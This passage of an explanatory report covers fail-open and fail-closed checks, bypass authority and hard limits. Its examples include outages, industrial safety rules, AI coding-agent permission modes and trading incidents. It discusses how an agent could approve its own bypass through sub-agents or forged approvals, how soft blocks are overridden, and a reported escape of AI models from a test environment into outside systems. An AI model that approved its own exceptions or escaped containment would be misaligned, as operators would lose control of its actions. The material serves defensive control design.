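Cloudflare's login service, Access, also failed closed. Most people who tried to log in got an error page instead of reaching the application, while those already logged in could continue. Many customers couldn't log in to Cloudflare's control panel to change their settings because its login page relied on Turnstile, another Cloudflare check that had failed.

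A second outage followed on 5 December. Cloudflare was strengthening its protection against a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular web framework, and an internal testing tool didn't support the change. Engineers turned the tool off with a kill switch that took effect worldwide within seconds. This exposed an old bug, which disrupted 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic for about 25 minutes. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) compares the choice between failing open and failing closed to the decision to rush out a security patch, since both trade security against reliability.

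After the December outage, Cloudflare (2025) promised that if a configuration file was corrupt or too large, its systems would use a known good state or pass the traffic without a score. Some services would probably let customers choose between failing open and failing closed.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (1 May 2026) reports that the work is complete and gives a more careful order of preference. A system first tries to "fail stale" by continuing to use the last good configuration. If it has none, it fails open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than no service. For Bot Management, Cloudflare chose to fail open. A system that fails stale can still load a file that is readable but wrong, so Cloudflare now also releases most configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if problems appear.

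### Which checks can fail open

The break-even rule helps to explain Cloudflare's choice. Suppose 30% of requests come from bots, the check catches 90% of them, and each bot that gets through costs the website a tenth of a cent. Then pdL is about 0.03 cents. If turning away a request costs the website an average of one cent in lost sales, the check should fail open, even though p is far higher than in the payment example. The result could change for a login page where attackers try out stolen passwords, since a customer could lose an account if one attempt succeeds, so it is sensible to let each website choose.

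A quota check can fail open for a similar reason. A customer who exceeds a quota for three hours uses more computing power than allowed, but Google can measure the excess and limit it once the check works again. Failing closed stopped services for customers around the world, nearly all of whom had presumably done nothing wrong.

Google's promise to fail open doesn't distinguish between quotas and the other checks. According to ThousandEyes, Service Control also handles authorisation and policy enforcement. If authorisation failed open, a stranger might read a customer's private data, and Google couldn't undo that. Dividing Service Control into parts would let Google choose a rule for each check, and authorisation should probably still fail closed.

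Payment authorisation differs from bot and quota checks in p, L and c. Thieves profit directly from an unchecked payment, so p can rise sharply in an outage. L can be large and hard to recover, while c is often small because most payments can wait an hour.

### Between open and closed

Cloudflare's last good configuration is an example of a degraded mode, in which a system keeps offering part of its service with weaker or older checks. Microsoft has built one for Entra ID, the service that handles logins for many companies. According to Virtualization Review (2026), this backup has run since 2021 on separate infrastructure and network paths. It stores login data for up to three days and always handles a small share of logins to confirm that it works.

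Microsoft's *Conditional Access* lists which users the backup system admits during an outage. The system refuses new sessions but extends existing ones if the user has already met the requirements, such as entering a second code. The request must also match a stored record of the same user, device, application and resource. Some company policies need live information that the backup system doesn't have. By default, it applies them using data from the start of the session, so it may miss later changes. Administrators can turn this off for sensitive applications, but an outage may then lock users out of those applications.

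A gateway can keep a copy of its policy in the same way and fail closed when the copy expires. If the shop changes its refund rules about once a month, at random times, a three-day-old copy has about a 10% chance of being out of date, and a four-hour-old copy about 0.6%. The shop could allow three days for order lookups and four hours for refunds.

A saved policy doesn't help if a classifier model fails, because each refund needs a new judgement. The gateway can instead switch to simpler local rules, such as allowing refunds under $50 to the account already on file and holding everything else. These rules will miss some fraud that the classifier would have caught, but most customers with small refunds won't have to wait.

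*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, allows even fewer actions when the check fails. It blocks ordinary actions but authorises a few emergency ones in advance, such as stopping or asking a person for help. A separate policy limits when the robot may use them. The shop's equivalent is read-only access. An attacker could still use the outage to collect customers' details, so the agent should see only the records of the customer it is serving.

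A lower spending cap is useful when the operator can't estimate p. If the gateway allows at most $1,000 of unchecked refunds per outage, the shop can lose no more than that, even if every refund is fraudulent. At the shop's normal rate of ten refunds an hour, averaging $40 each, the cap would last two and a half hours. After that, the gateway would hold further refunds until the checker recovered. It should keep the running total somewhere that doesn't depend on the checker, or the same fault could disable both.

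## Who may bypass a check, and under what conditions

A gateway that fails closed will sometimes hold a refund that should go out, and a checker will sometimes deny one it should have allowed. Someone at the shop therefore needs the authority to grant a bypass, an exception that lets an action proceed without the check or despite a denial.

### Denied, unchecked or switched off

Suppose the checker denies a $40 refund for a lamp because the order is 95 days old and the limit is 90. A supervisor knows that the manufacturer has recalled the lamp, so the shop owes the customer the money. The supervisor overrides the denial by letting the refund through. If the checker is down, there is no verdict to override, and the supervisor lets the refund go ahead unchecked. If the supervisor switches the checker off, every refund goes through until someone switches it back on.

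Overriding a denial is much riskier than bypassing a checker that is down by accident. Suppose, as before, that 1% of proposed refunds are harmful, and that the checker catches 90% of those and wrongly denies 0.5% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 refunds, it denies 90 harmful ones and about 50 harmless ones, so nearly two-thirds of denied refunds are harmful. Among refunds stuck in an accidental outage, only 1% are harmful. A supervisor should therefore have a fact that the checker lacked, such as the recall, before overriding a denial, while during an outage it is enough to apply the refund policy by hand.

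The risk grows the longer the checker stays off. If someone switches it off at 6 p.m. on Friday and forgets about it until 8 a.m. on Monday, 620 refunds go out unchecked at ten an hour. The checker would have stopped about six of them.

If the shop's software has a single permission called "bypass", anyone who can bypass the checker for one customer's $40 can also leave it off all weekend. The shop needs a separate permission for each.

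### What the process industry requires

Chemical plants and oil platforms have long had rules for bypassing safety checks. Their safety systems use sensors, control logic and valves to shut equipment down when, for example, the pressure gets too high. Engineers have to test and repair the sensors while the plant is running, and without a bypass each test could cause a shutdown.

*Safety Bypass and Override*, an article on the trade website Instrumentation Tools, quotes the conditions for bypassing a safety device in the current edition of IEC 61511, the process industry's safety standard. A plant may keep running with a safety device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that compensating measures are in place and reduce the risk enough. A compensating measure is a planned and documented substitute for the missing protection. Every bypass needs authorisation, a visible indication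 and an entry in a log. Operators must know how long the bypass may last, what to do while it is in place and what to do before they remove it.

Alarms and the manual shutdown must keep working during a bypass. The bypass stops a sensor from triggering the automatic shutdown, but the sensor's reading still reaches the operator. The shop can similarly leave the checker running during an override and record its results, so that a reviewer can later see what it would have blocked.

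IEC (2003), the first edition of the standard, required key locks or passwords on bypass switches. It also directed designers to minimise the need for bypasses while the plant is running.

Ed Marszal, a longtime member of the American committee that works on the standard, explains the time limit in a podcast from his company, Kenexis, which sells software for managing bypasses. The plant's risk calculation already assumes a maximum repair time, often 72 hours, and a longer bypass makes the plant riskier than its managers agreed to. Marszal says the 72-hour figure comes from letting a device that fails at 5:30 on a Friday afternoon wait for Monday's day shift. The shop should check its own limit against the checker downtime it has planned for. If that is 8.8 hours a year, one 72-hour bypass uses up about eight years' allowance.

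If no other device does the same job as the one in bypass, a person usually has to do it. Marszal says that this person must know which measurement to watch, at what value to act and what action to take. The plan also has to show that a person can react in time. An employee who approves each refund can therefore replace a checker that acts before the money leaves, but one who reads a list of payments each morning can't, because they see the payments too late.

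The US federal regulation *General platform operations* (eCFR) allows offshore crews to bypass a safety device only for startup, maintenance or testing. They may take only the minimum number out of service and must mark each one. Until the devices are working again, someone must monitor the conditions they normally guard against and be able to shut down production. Crews need the regulator's approval before they bypass an emergency system, such as fire or gas detection, for startup. Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, requires companies to choose their compensating measures in advance and each shift to tell the next one the status of the safety systems.

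### What inspectors found offshore

People don't always follow written rules for bypasses. BSEE (2025), the American offshore safety regulator, inspected five production platforms run by five companies. Several had procedures for tagging and tracking bypasses, but their staff weren't recording bypasses properly. Several also had procedures that called for bypass audits, but the inspectors received none.

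Crews often chose a broader bypass than they needed. Some sensors protect against both high and low pressure, and startup may require bypassing only the low-pressure protection, but the popular "maintenance bypass" disabled both. In some control rooms, operators could bypass a whole group of devices with one selector, and usually only their competence kept the number of bypassed devices to a minimum.

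Bypasses also lasted too long. Companies blamed extended bypasses of some equipment on nuisance trips and alarms from causes such as waves and weather. One company allowed 12-hour bypasses after only a conversation between the control room operator and the installation's manager.

During construction on one platform, a project team changed the control logic so that it ignored groups of safety devices. Nobody reversed the change, so the platform went back into production with its entire safety system in bypass, without the crew knowing.

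BSEE gives no counts, and five platforms are a small sample, so we can't tell from the alert how common these failures are. But a software team could easily make the construction team's mistake by disabling the checker for a test and then releasing the test settings with the product. To guard against this, the shop's gateway should list every active bypass at startup and should not run if any has no end time.

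### Why the agent must not approve its own bypass

An agent may request a bypass, but it must not grant one. If the agent's model misreads an order and proposes the wrong refund, it will probably misread the order again when deciding whether to allow an exception. The action and the check then fail for the same reason, and the gateway gives the shop little protection. The pressure to complete the user's task also gives the agent a reason to approve the bypass.

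Customers can also supply false approvals, and the agent may believe a message such as "your supervisor has already agreed to this". The gateway should therefore accept approvals only from a staff account that neither the agent nor its sub-agents have credentials for. If the rule didn't cover sub-agents, the agent could delegate the approval to one of them.

If a user tells Claude Code to wait for a review before deploying, the classifier blocks deployment until the user lifts the restriction in a later message. Anthropic states that the agent cannot lift the restriction by deciding for itself that the condition has been met. The classifier also blocks the agent from approving its own code changes and from starting another agent that runs without human approval or a sandbox (an environment that limits what the agent can reach).

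The classifier reads the restriction on deployment from the conversation each time, so the restriction can be lost when software shortens a long conversation. The NCSC has warned that instructions in general can be lost this way. Anthropic recommends a deny rule in the settings for any restriction that must be guaranteed.

### A bypass rule for the refund agent

The table sets out a complete rule for the shop. The amounts and times are illustrative.

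| | Override one denied refund | Pay one refund while the checker is down | Switch the checker off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may grant it | A supervisor who hasn't handled the customer's case | Any refunds supervisor on shift | The payments manager and the on-call engineer together |
| What it covers | One order, amount, account and idempotency key | One order, amount, account and idempotency key | Refunds of up to $50 to accounts already on file |
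| When it ends | After one payment attempt or 30 minutes | After one payment attempt or 30 minutes | After two hours or $1,000 in refunds |
| Reason required | A fact the checker lacked | Why the customer can't wait | The fault or repair, with its ticket number |
| Compensating measure | The supervisor confirms the fact in the shop's records | The supervisor applies the refund policy by hand | A named person watches the payments and can stop the agent |
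| Later review | A second supervisor, the next working day | The checker, once it recovers, and a supervisor if it would have denied the refund | The checker, for every refund paid, and the finance director within two working days |

The log records who requested the bypass, who granted it, the exact action, the reason, the start and end times, and the result. The gateway writes the entry before it releases any money, and it refuses the bypass if the log is unavailable.

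When the two hours run out, the gateway goes back to holding refunds. If the repair isn't finished, the manager and the engineer have to grant a new bypass, with a new reason. At the shop's usual rate of refunds, the bypass would reach its time limit before the $1,000 cap.

Nobody may use a bypass to refund more than the customer paid, to send money to a bank account that the customer hasn't confirmed, or to approve a refund to themselves. Nobody may bypass the log, the spending cap or the control that stops the agent, either. Trading firms call rules like these hard limits. The 90-day rule is a soft limit because an authorised person can override it.

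The agent's tool for changing bank details has no bypass. If a customer urgently needs a change, an employee can make it by hand after calling the phone number on file.

For the recalled lamp, the agent sends the supervisor the order number and the customer's explanation. The supervisor looks up the recall in the shop's product database, since the agent's summary could be wrong, and approves the refund. The gateway then issues a permit that waives the 90-day rule for this one payment. The $500 limit, the spending cap and the protection against paying twice still apply. The next day, a second supervisor reads the entry and asks for a new rule covering recalled products, so the next customer won't need a bypass.

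The supervisor's approval may take several minutes. Hospitals often can't wait that long, so they use break-glass access, where staff get in immediately and have their reason reviewed later. Avoiding a late refund seldom justifies break-glass access.

### One retry in Codex

When the reviewer agent in OpenAI's Codex denies an action, the user can override the denial by opening a list of up to ten recent denials and approving the action there. According to OpenAI, the approval covers only one retry of that exact action in the same context.

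The retry then goes back to the reviewer. Codex adds a marker showing that the user has approved the action. The reviewer takes this into account but can still deny the action if users aren't allowed to overrule that class of denial under the policy.

This design works well when the first denial came from missing information, because the reviewer learns from the approval what the user wants. Running the check again also reduces the need for a compensating measure. But if the reviewer misunderstood the action, it may repeat its mistake. OpenAI's description mentions no requirement to give a reason for the override, and without one, a company that reviews overrides later would learn less about which rules to fix. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer around the start of August 2026, so some of these details may have changed.

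### Blocks and approvals in Claude Code

Claude Code's classifier has two levels of block. Anthropic explains that a soft block can be overridden by an exception in the settings or by a user's message that directly describes the action. For example, the classifier by default blocks a "force-push", which overwrites the history of a shared code repository. A user can authorise one by writing "force-push this branch", but not by writing "clean up the repo". The approval covers one action, so the classifier will block the next force-push unless the user has granted standing permission.

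Nothing the user writes in the conversation can override a hard block. The built-in hard block stops the agent from sending sensitive data, such as source code or passwords, to outside destinations. It applies only in auto mode, so the user can still switch to another mode and approve the action there, or run the command themselves.

Users can also remove a hard block by accident when they try to add one. If they write their own list of hard blocks, it replaces the default rule unless the list includes a marker that brings that rule in.

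A developer's personal exception can override a soft block set by the company. For actions that must never run, Anthropic tells companies to use deny rules in centrally managed settings. These rules take effect before the classifier evaluates the action, and developers can't override them.

### Claude Code's bypass mode

Claude Code also has a mode, bypassPermissions, that turns off most of the checks. Deny rules still apply in this mode, and so do rules that tell Claude Code to ask first. Claude Code also still asks the user before deleting a critical folder, though another setting can turn off that prompt.

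The user must enable the mode at launch and accept a warning. A project's own settings files can't turn it on, which protects someone who downloads a stranger's code. Administrators can forbid it for a whole company. Anthropic advises using it only in isolated environments, such as a container without internet access, where the agent can't damage the host machine. Isolation is the compensating measure, but Anthropic mostly leaves it to the user.

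Unlike a bypass under the plants' rules, Claude Code's bypass mode has no end time or stated reason. After a user accepts the warning once, Claude Code does not show it again in later sessions, and the user can make the mode the default.

The bypassPermissions mode can also affect more than the user intended. Plan mode normally prevents the agent from editing files until the user approves a plan. In terminal sessions where bypassPermissions is available, Claude Code still instructs the agent to plan first but doesn't block its edits. The offshore crews had the same problem when they disabled high-pressure protection along with low-pressure protection.

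### How people use approvals and bypasses

In August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default for most of its individual and team plans, it reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions had begun in bypass mode. In June, 49.5% of active command-line users had a standing rule to allow shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the bypass sessions ran in isolated environments, where the mode is much less dangerous.

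The approval rate alone doesn't show whether people notice dangerous commands, so Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did not run the dangerous command, because only the displayed text had changed.

| | Caught the dangerous command |
|---|---|
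| Testers | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) |
| Auto mode's classifier, on the same commands | 937 of 1,053 (89%) |

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change with the length of the session.

The testers would also have been a poor backup for the classifier, catching only six of the 116 commands it missed. Requiring both to approve a command would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

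The vendor ran this study itself, and the results support a product change it was announcing. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own work at risk, and people may look harder at a command that could delete their own files. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. The published results don't include how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in the same sessions, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053.

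Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but the people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

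### When a stricter check protects less

A strict check that looks better in testing can stop fewer harmful actions in use than a milder one if users switch it off more often. If a check catches a share d of harmful actions while it is on, and users switch it off for a share s of their work, it stops a share (1 − s)d overall, assuming harmful actions are equally common whether the check is on or off. A strict check that catches 95% but is off for a quarter of the work therefore stops about 71%, while a milder one that catches 85% and is off for only 5% of the work stops about 81%.

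An easy override has a similar effect. Suppose the shop's supervisors approved 97% of override requests without looking closely, and the agent requested one after every denial. A checker that caught 90% of harmful refunds would then stop less than 3% of them, even though the log would show that an authorised person had approved each override.

Making the bypass harder to obtain doesn't solve this by itself, because people may then switch the check off. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because "permission fatigue" was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. The classifier has issued denials in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May. This is one customer's example from Anthropic's own announcement, but it fits the inspectors' account of crews who left devices in bypass because of nuisance trips.

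### Reducing the need for bypasses

The best remedy is to fix the false alarms that make people want a bypass. IEC's first edition already required plants to monitor the causes of false trips. If too many ordinary actions need review in Codex, OpenAI similarly advises users to add narrow permissions for them, such as one for running a project's tests, before teaching the reviewer to approve them. It warns that broad permissions can remove the boundary the reviewer is meant to guard. The logic is sound, though OpenAI offers no measurements to support this advice. At the shop, five overrides in a week for the same recalled lamp would be a good reason to change the rule.

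Showing people fewer prompts should also help, but Anthropic's experiment suggests the gain would be modest. Even early in a session, after few prompts, the testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands. A classifier can take over most routine reviews, so people can concentrate on the few decisions where they have information that the classifier doesn't receive. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

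The content of an approval request may matter as much as the frequency of requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They evidently read the plans, although many rejections probably reflect a preference for another approach rather than a safety concern. The shop could therefore show its supervisors the customer, the rule that the refund breaks and the agent's evidence, instead of a bare tool call with an "approve" button.

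Broad permissions can also outlast the reason people granted them. When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends any standing rule that would let the agent run arbitrary code, and restores it when the user leaves. The classifier therefore checks commands that the old rule would have let through, and the user doesn't have to remember to remove the rule. Narrower rules stay in force.

A company can test its own reviewers the way Anthropic tested its paid reviewers. Once a month, the shop could put a fake override request in a supervisor's queue for a refund that plainly breaks the policy, with no real payment attached. If supervisors approve most of these requests, the shop should stop counting their approval as a compensating measure and lower the amounts they can release.

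## Finance: hard limits before an order or payment goes out

A shop may lose $40 if a supervisor wrongly approves a refund, but a trading firm can lose millions of dollars in the time it takes someone to read a warning. Financial firms therefore usually check each order or payment with software and hold it if the check fails.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates share trading. Its *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* gives the example of a faulty program that places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. In two minutes it would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

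Mistakes are also hard to reverse. Exchanges cancel some trades at plainly wrong prices, but most trades stand. A bank that has sent a wire transfer usually can't get the money back unless the recipient agrees.

Holding an order usually costs much less than sending a bad one. If the shop wants to buy $10,000 of shares and the price rises 0.5% while the order waits, the delay costs $50. Under the break-even rule, a large possible loss and a small cost of delay both favour failing closed. Some payments, such as payroll, are more urgent, because staff paid three days late may miss their rent.

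### The SEC's rule for brokers

Every order on an American exchange carries the identifier of the broker responsible for it. Before 2010, some brokers let customers trade under the broker's identifier without any checks, an arrangement known as naked access. The SEC cited an estimate that naked access accounted for 38% of daily US share trading.

Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, ended this. A broker must have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or that look like mistakes. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

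The broker must also keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control". It may buy the software from another company, as long as that company is independent of the customer. Only the broker may adjust the controls, except for some regulatory checks, which it may assign to another broker. A customer therefore can't loosen the limits on its own orders, just as the shop's agent can't approve its own bypass.

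According to the SEC staff's non-binding *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), a broker can't comply with the rule by sending a forbidden order and quickly cancelling it, because the exchange might fill the order first. After an order trips a limit, the broker may raise the limit if the circumstances justify it, but should record its reasons.

Neither document specifies what should happen when a check crashes. But the SEC said in 2010 that its rule would effectively prohibit any access to an exchange without pre-trade controls. A broker whose checks are down has no working controls, so the natural reading is that it must hold its orders.

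Some brokers' controls are still inadequate. *Market Access Rule*, from the industry's self-regulator FINRA, describes firms that exclude certain types of order from their price controls, set unreasonable limits, or let an exchange choose the limits for them.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares when a software update nearly destroyed it. The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes the case. Knight was updating eight servers that sent orders to exchanges, and a technician missed one. That server still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders accidentally switched it on. Knight had since moved the code that tracked when the function had bought enough shares, so the function kept buying and selling.

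In about 45 minutes, Knight Capital's system sent millions of orders while trying to fill 212 customer requests. The firm lost over $460 million, an average of about $170,000 a second.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but exceeding it did not block orders. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. If these positions had built up evenly, they would have passed $2 million in about a second. An automatic stop at that limit would probably have prevented nearly all the loss.

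Without one, staff tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made those servers run the old function too.

SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight Capital in its first case under Rule 15c3-5. The law firm WilmerHale's summary, *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, includes the lesson that firms should have controls that halt a system in response to its own abnormal behaviour. For an AI agent, this control would be a circuit breaker on the agent itself.

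### Kill functions and overrides in the EU

EU law is more specific about how to stop a trading program and who may restart it. The main text is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which traders call RTS 6 and which binds investment firms that trade by algorithm.

Article 15 requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders, and on the number of messages a firm sends to an exchange. A firm must also cap how many times a strategy can run. When a strategy reaches its cap, the system must switch off automatically and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

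Article 12 requires a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unfilled orders on every exchange it uses. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order. An operator whose ten agents share one login couldn't tell which agent placed an order, and might have to stop all ten to be sure of stopping the right one.

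After cancelling its unfilled orders, a firm still holds the shares it has already bought. Article 14 therefore requires a plan for managing both outstanding orders and positions. The firm must also be able to shut its system down without disrupting the market.

Article 15 allows a firm to send an order that its own controls have blocked only for a specific trade, on a temporary basis and in exceptional circumstances. The firm's risk managers must verify the exception, and a designated person must authorise it. This is similar to the shop's rule for overriding one denied refund. It is narrower than raising a limit, which the SEC's staff allow, because a raised limit applies to every later order until someone lowers it.

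### Soft and hard limits at Citigroup

A trader can override a soft limit but not a hard one. Citigroup's London trading arm had both kinds on 2 May 2022, when one of its traders made a very large typing mistake.

According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order form had one field for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion, more than 7,000 times the intended amount.

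The trader checked a field that normally showed the basket's value. But the price feed was down, so the software had used a default price of −1, and the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see.

The basket then reached the limits in the order-entry system:

| What the limit applied to | Soft limit | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the order for one stock | $50 million | $2 billion |
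| Number of shares in one order | Not reported | 200 million |
| Order as a share of the stock's average daily trading | 30% | None on this route |
| Value of the whole basket | $100 million | None |

The order produced 711 warnings in a single pop-up window, which showed 18 at a time. Hard limits triggered 65 of the 711, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the UK's bank regulator. The trader clicked a button that overrode all the soft warnings at once, without scrolling down. The hard limits cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion. A second window showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

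Citigroup's trading system rejected seven more orders and began selling the rest in small pieces. In 14 minutes it sold $1.4 billion of shares, while its automatic controls suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion. A broad index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close. The trader then noticed a strange figure in a risk report and, after several attempts, cancelled the remaining orders. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

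A hard limit on the whole basket would have stopped the order before any of it reached the market. Citigroup's New York desk had such a limit, $4 billion at the time, but the London desk did not. The $2 billion hard limit on single stocks was too high to make up for this, since the 291 orders that got past it averaged only about $670 million each.

The soft limit on the basket also had a fault. Without the price feed, the software couldn't calculate the basket's value, and the warning said the figure "cannot be found". The check failed open because the software listed this warning with the ordinary soft ones, and one click overrode them all. Displaying the right figure might not have helped, since the trader also approved the window that displayed $196 billion. A safer design would cancel any basket whose value the software can't calculate.

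Another control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage, but the limit had become too loose. Citigroup raised it from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and didn't review it until after the incident. At 5%, the control would have suspended more orders.

The people monitoring trades didn't stop the order either. The team that normally watched the desk's trades was on leave, and the team covering for it didn't escalate 284 alerts about large orders. A third team, whose software had filtered out most of the alerts, emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

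The EU's markets supervisor, ESMA, gives more detailed advice on such limits in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). It expects firms that trade by algorithm to have hard limits and strongly recommends adding soft ones. A trader shouldn't be able to override a hard limit, even with a colleague's consent, unless the firm first reviews the limit. Any change to the limit should involve risk and compliance staff. ESMA also recommends that overriding a soft limit take some effort, such as retyping the order's details. Doing so might have led Citigroup's trader to notice the wrong field.

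The limits should apply both to the whole order and to the pieces an algorithm divides it into. Otherwise a trader could avoid a hard limit by splitting the order. The shop needs the same protection, because an agent could turn a forbidden $700 refund into two permitted refunds of $350.

### Halting the whole market

American exchanges also have a market-wide circuit breaker, which trips on a fall in the S&P 500, an index of large companies.

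| Fall from the previous day's close | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

The exchanges stop applying the first two halts at 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the normal close. They adopted these thresholds after the crash of May 2010 and used the 7% halt four times in March 2020. The halts are binding because the SEC approves the exchanges' rules and brokers must follow them.

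A trading halt gives traders time to find out why prices are falling. It can also make the fall worse, because traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it starts. In January 2016, China introduced halts at falls of 5% and 7%. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator then suspended the system. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, which may have encouraged traders to sell once the first halt ended.

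A trading agent's unfilled orders can become outdated during a halt. If the agent priced an order before a 7% fall, the gateway should recheck or cancel it before trading resumes.

### Orders that should still get through

Blocking every message to an exchange can increase a loss. Suppose a trading agent has ten unfilled buy orders when its checker goes down. If the gateway blocks cancellations as well as new orders, all ten buy orders can still fill while prices fall. Cancelling a buy order commits no new money, so the gateway should allow it without the checker's approval.

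RTS 6 requires a limit on messages that covers cancellations as well as new orders, so an agent that has sent too many orders might be unable to cancel them. A firm can avoid this by reserving part of the allowance for cancellations.

Some orders protect the agent's existing holdings, so cancelling them is risky. A stop-loss order, for example, sells shares automatically if the price falls below a set level. The gateway should keep such orders in place unless a person decides otherwise.

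Selling shares that the agent already owns also reduces what it can lose. But a sale is a new order, and both the SEC's staff and ESMA say that pre-trade checks apply to all orders. A firm that wants to keep selling during an outage therefore needs a simple backup checker, preferably one that shares no software or data feed with the main one.

The backup must count unfilled orders as well as current holdings. If the agent owns 1,000 shares and proposes two sales of 1,000 shares each, either sale alone looks like a reduction, but together they would leave the agent owing 1,000 shares it doesn't have.

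### Small card payments

When a customer pays by card, the card network normally asks the bank that issued the card for approval. If the bank doesn't answer in time, the network can approve or decline the payment on the bank's behalf, which Visa and Mastercard call stand-in processing. The bank sets the conditions beforehand, such as a maximum amount, and generally bears the loss if an approved payment turns out to be fraudulent.

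Suppose declining an honest customer costs the bank $1 in lost fees and goodwill, 1% of payments are fraudulent, and the bank's own check would catch 90% of those. Under the break-even rule, the bank would then approve any payment under about $110.

As with the shop's refunds, the bank needs a limit on the total. EU payment law has one for small online payments. A bank may skip the customer's second security step, such as a code sent to a phone, for payments of up to €30. It must require the step again once these payments exceed €100 in total or after five in a row, depending on which limit it uses.

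### AI agents at banks and trading firms

The trading rules cover any software that does the same work, including AI agents. ESMA defines an algorithm as computerised rules that determine at least one feature of an order, such as its price, timing or size. An AI agent that decides how many shares to buy would fit this definition. The rules still apply if a person approves each order or if the firm bought the agent from another company.

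ESMA also expects firms to consider the risks of AI-generated trading signals when they set their limits. The EU's AI Act doesn't currently class AI trading as high-risk, but ESMA notes that the list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year.

Some American banks have voluntarily gone further. Abdullahi (2026) reported in October, in *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns*, that major banks were restricting AI agents' access to customers' accounts. On 23 November, Reuters reported in *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) that some banks had tightened controls on agents they had built themselves. The banks acted after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July and broke into systems at Hugging Face and other organisations.

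According to Reuters, the banks are limiting how long agents can work and which systems they can use, and are keeping passwords and records out of the agents' reach. A longer version of the report in Hindustan Times, *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, adds that banks are reviewing kill switches that would disconnect an agent and identify any processes it had created.

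One source also told Reuters that banks are testing backup processes for loans, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. Backups are especially important for fraud detection because an agent that screens payments is itself a safety check.

These measures are the banks' own policy, not law. Reuters relies on anonymous sources, and only one of them described the time limits.

### Signed permission to spend

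Payment and technology companies are developing ways for an agent to prove what its user has allowed it to buy. Google published one, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. It records the user's instructions in mandates, which are cryptographically signed so that any later change can be detected. A user who is present can sign the exact basket and price, while one who will be away can sign conditions in advance, such as "running shoes for under $120, before Friday".

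OpenAI and the payments company Stripe launched another protocol the same month, the Agentic Commerce Protocol. It can give a seller a payment token that works only up to a set amount and for a limited time. Both protocols bind only companies that agree to use them, and a mandate doesn't replace any check the law requires.

A mandate can serve as a hard limit, because the agent can't raise the amount without invalidating the signature. The seller can also check the signature while the user is asleep or offline. But a valid signature doesn't show whether the agent has already spent the money, so two sellers could both accept the same $120 mandate if the agent presents it to them at once. The bank or payment provider therefore has to keep a running total, as the shop does for refunds.

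The user may also have withdrawn the mandate since signing it, so the seller needs either a live check that it is still valid or a short expiry time, as with a website's certificate. And a mandate can't prevent every mistake within its terms, such as an agent buying the wrong shoes for $119.

### Sanctions screening

Governments ban payments to certain people and organisations, and firms usually check recipients' names against official lists before paying. American sanctions law prohibits the payment itself, and a firm can face a civil penalty even if it didn't know the recipient was on a list. The law doesn't specify what software should do when the screening service is down, but holding the payment is the sensible choice because no supervisor can waive the ban.

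A match may be a false alarm, since many people share a name. A compliance officer can release the payment after confirming from a date of birth or address that the recipient is someone else. If the match is real, only a government licence can permit the payment.

Instant euro transfers must arrive within ten seconds, so the EU requires banks to do sanctions screening beforehand. Banks must check their own customers against the EU's sanctions lists at least once a day and whenever the lists change, and they may not repeat that check during a transfer. A brief outage of the screening service therefore doesn't delay payments.

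### Rules for a payment agent

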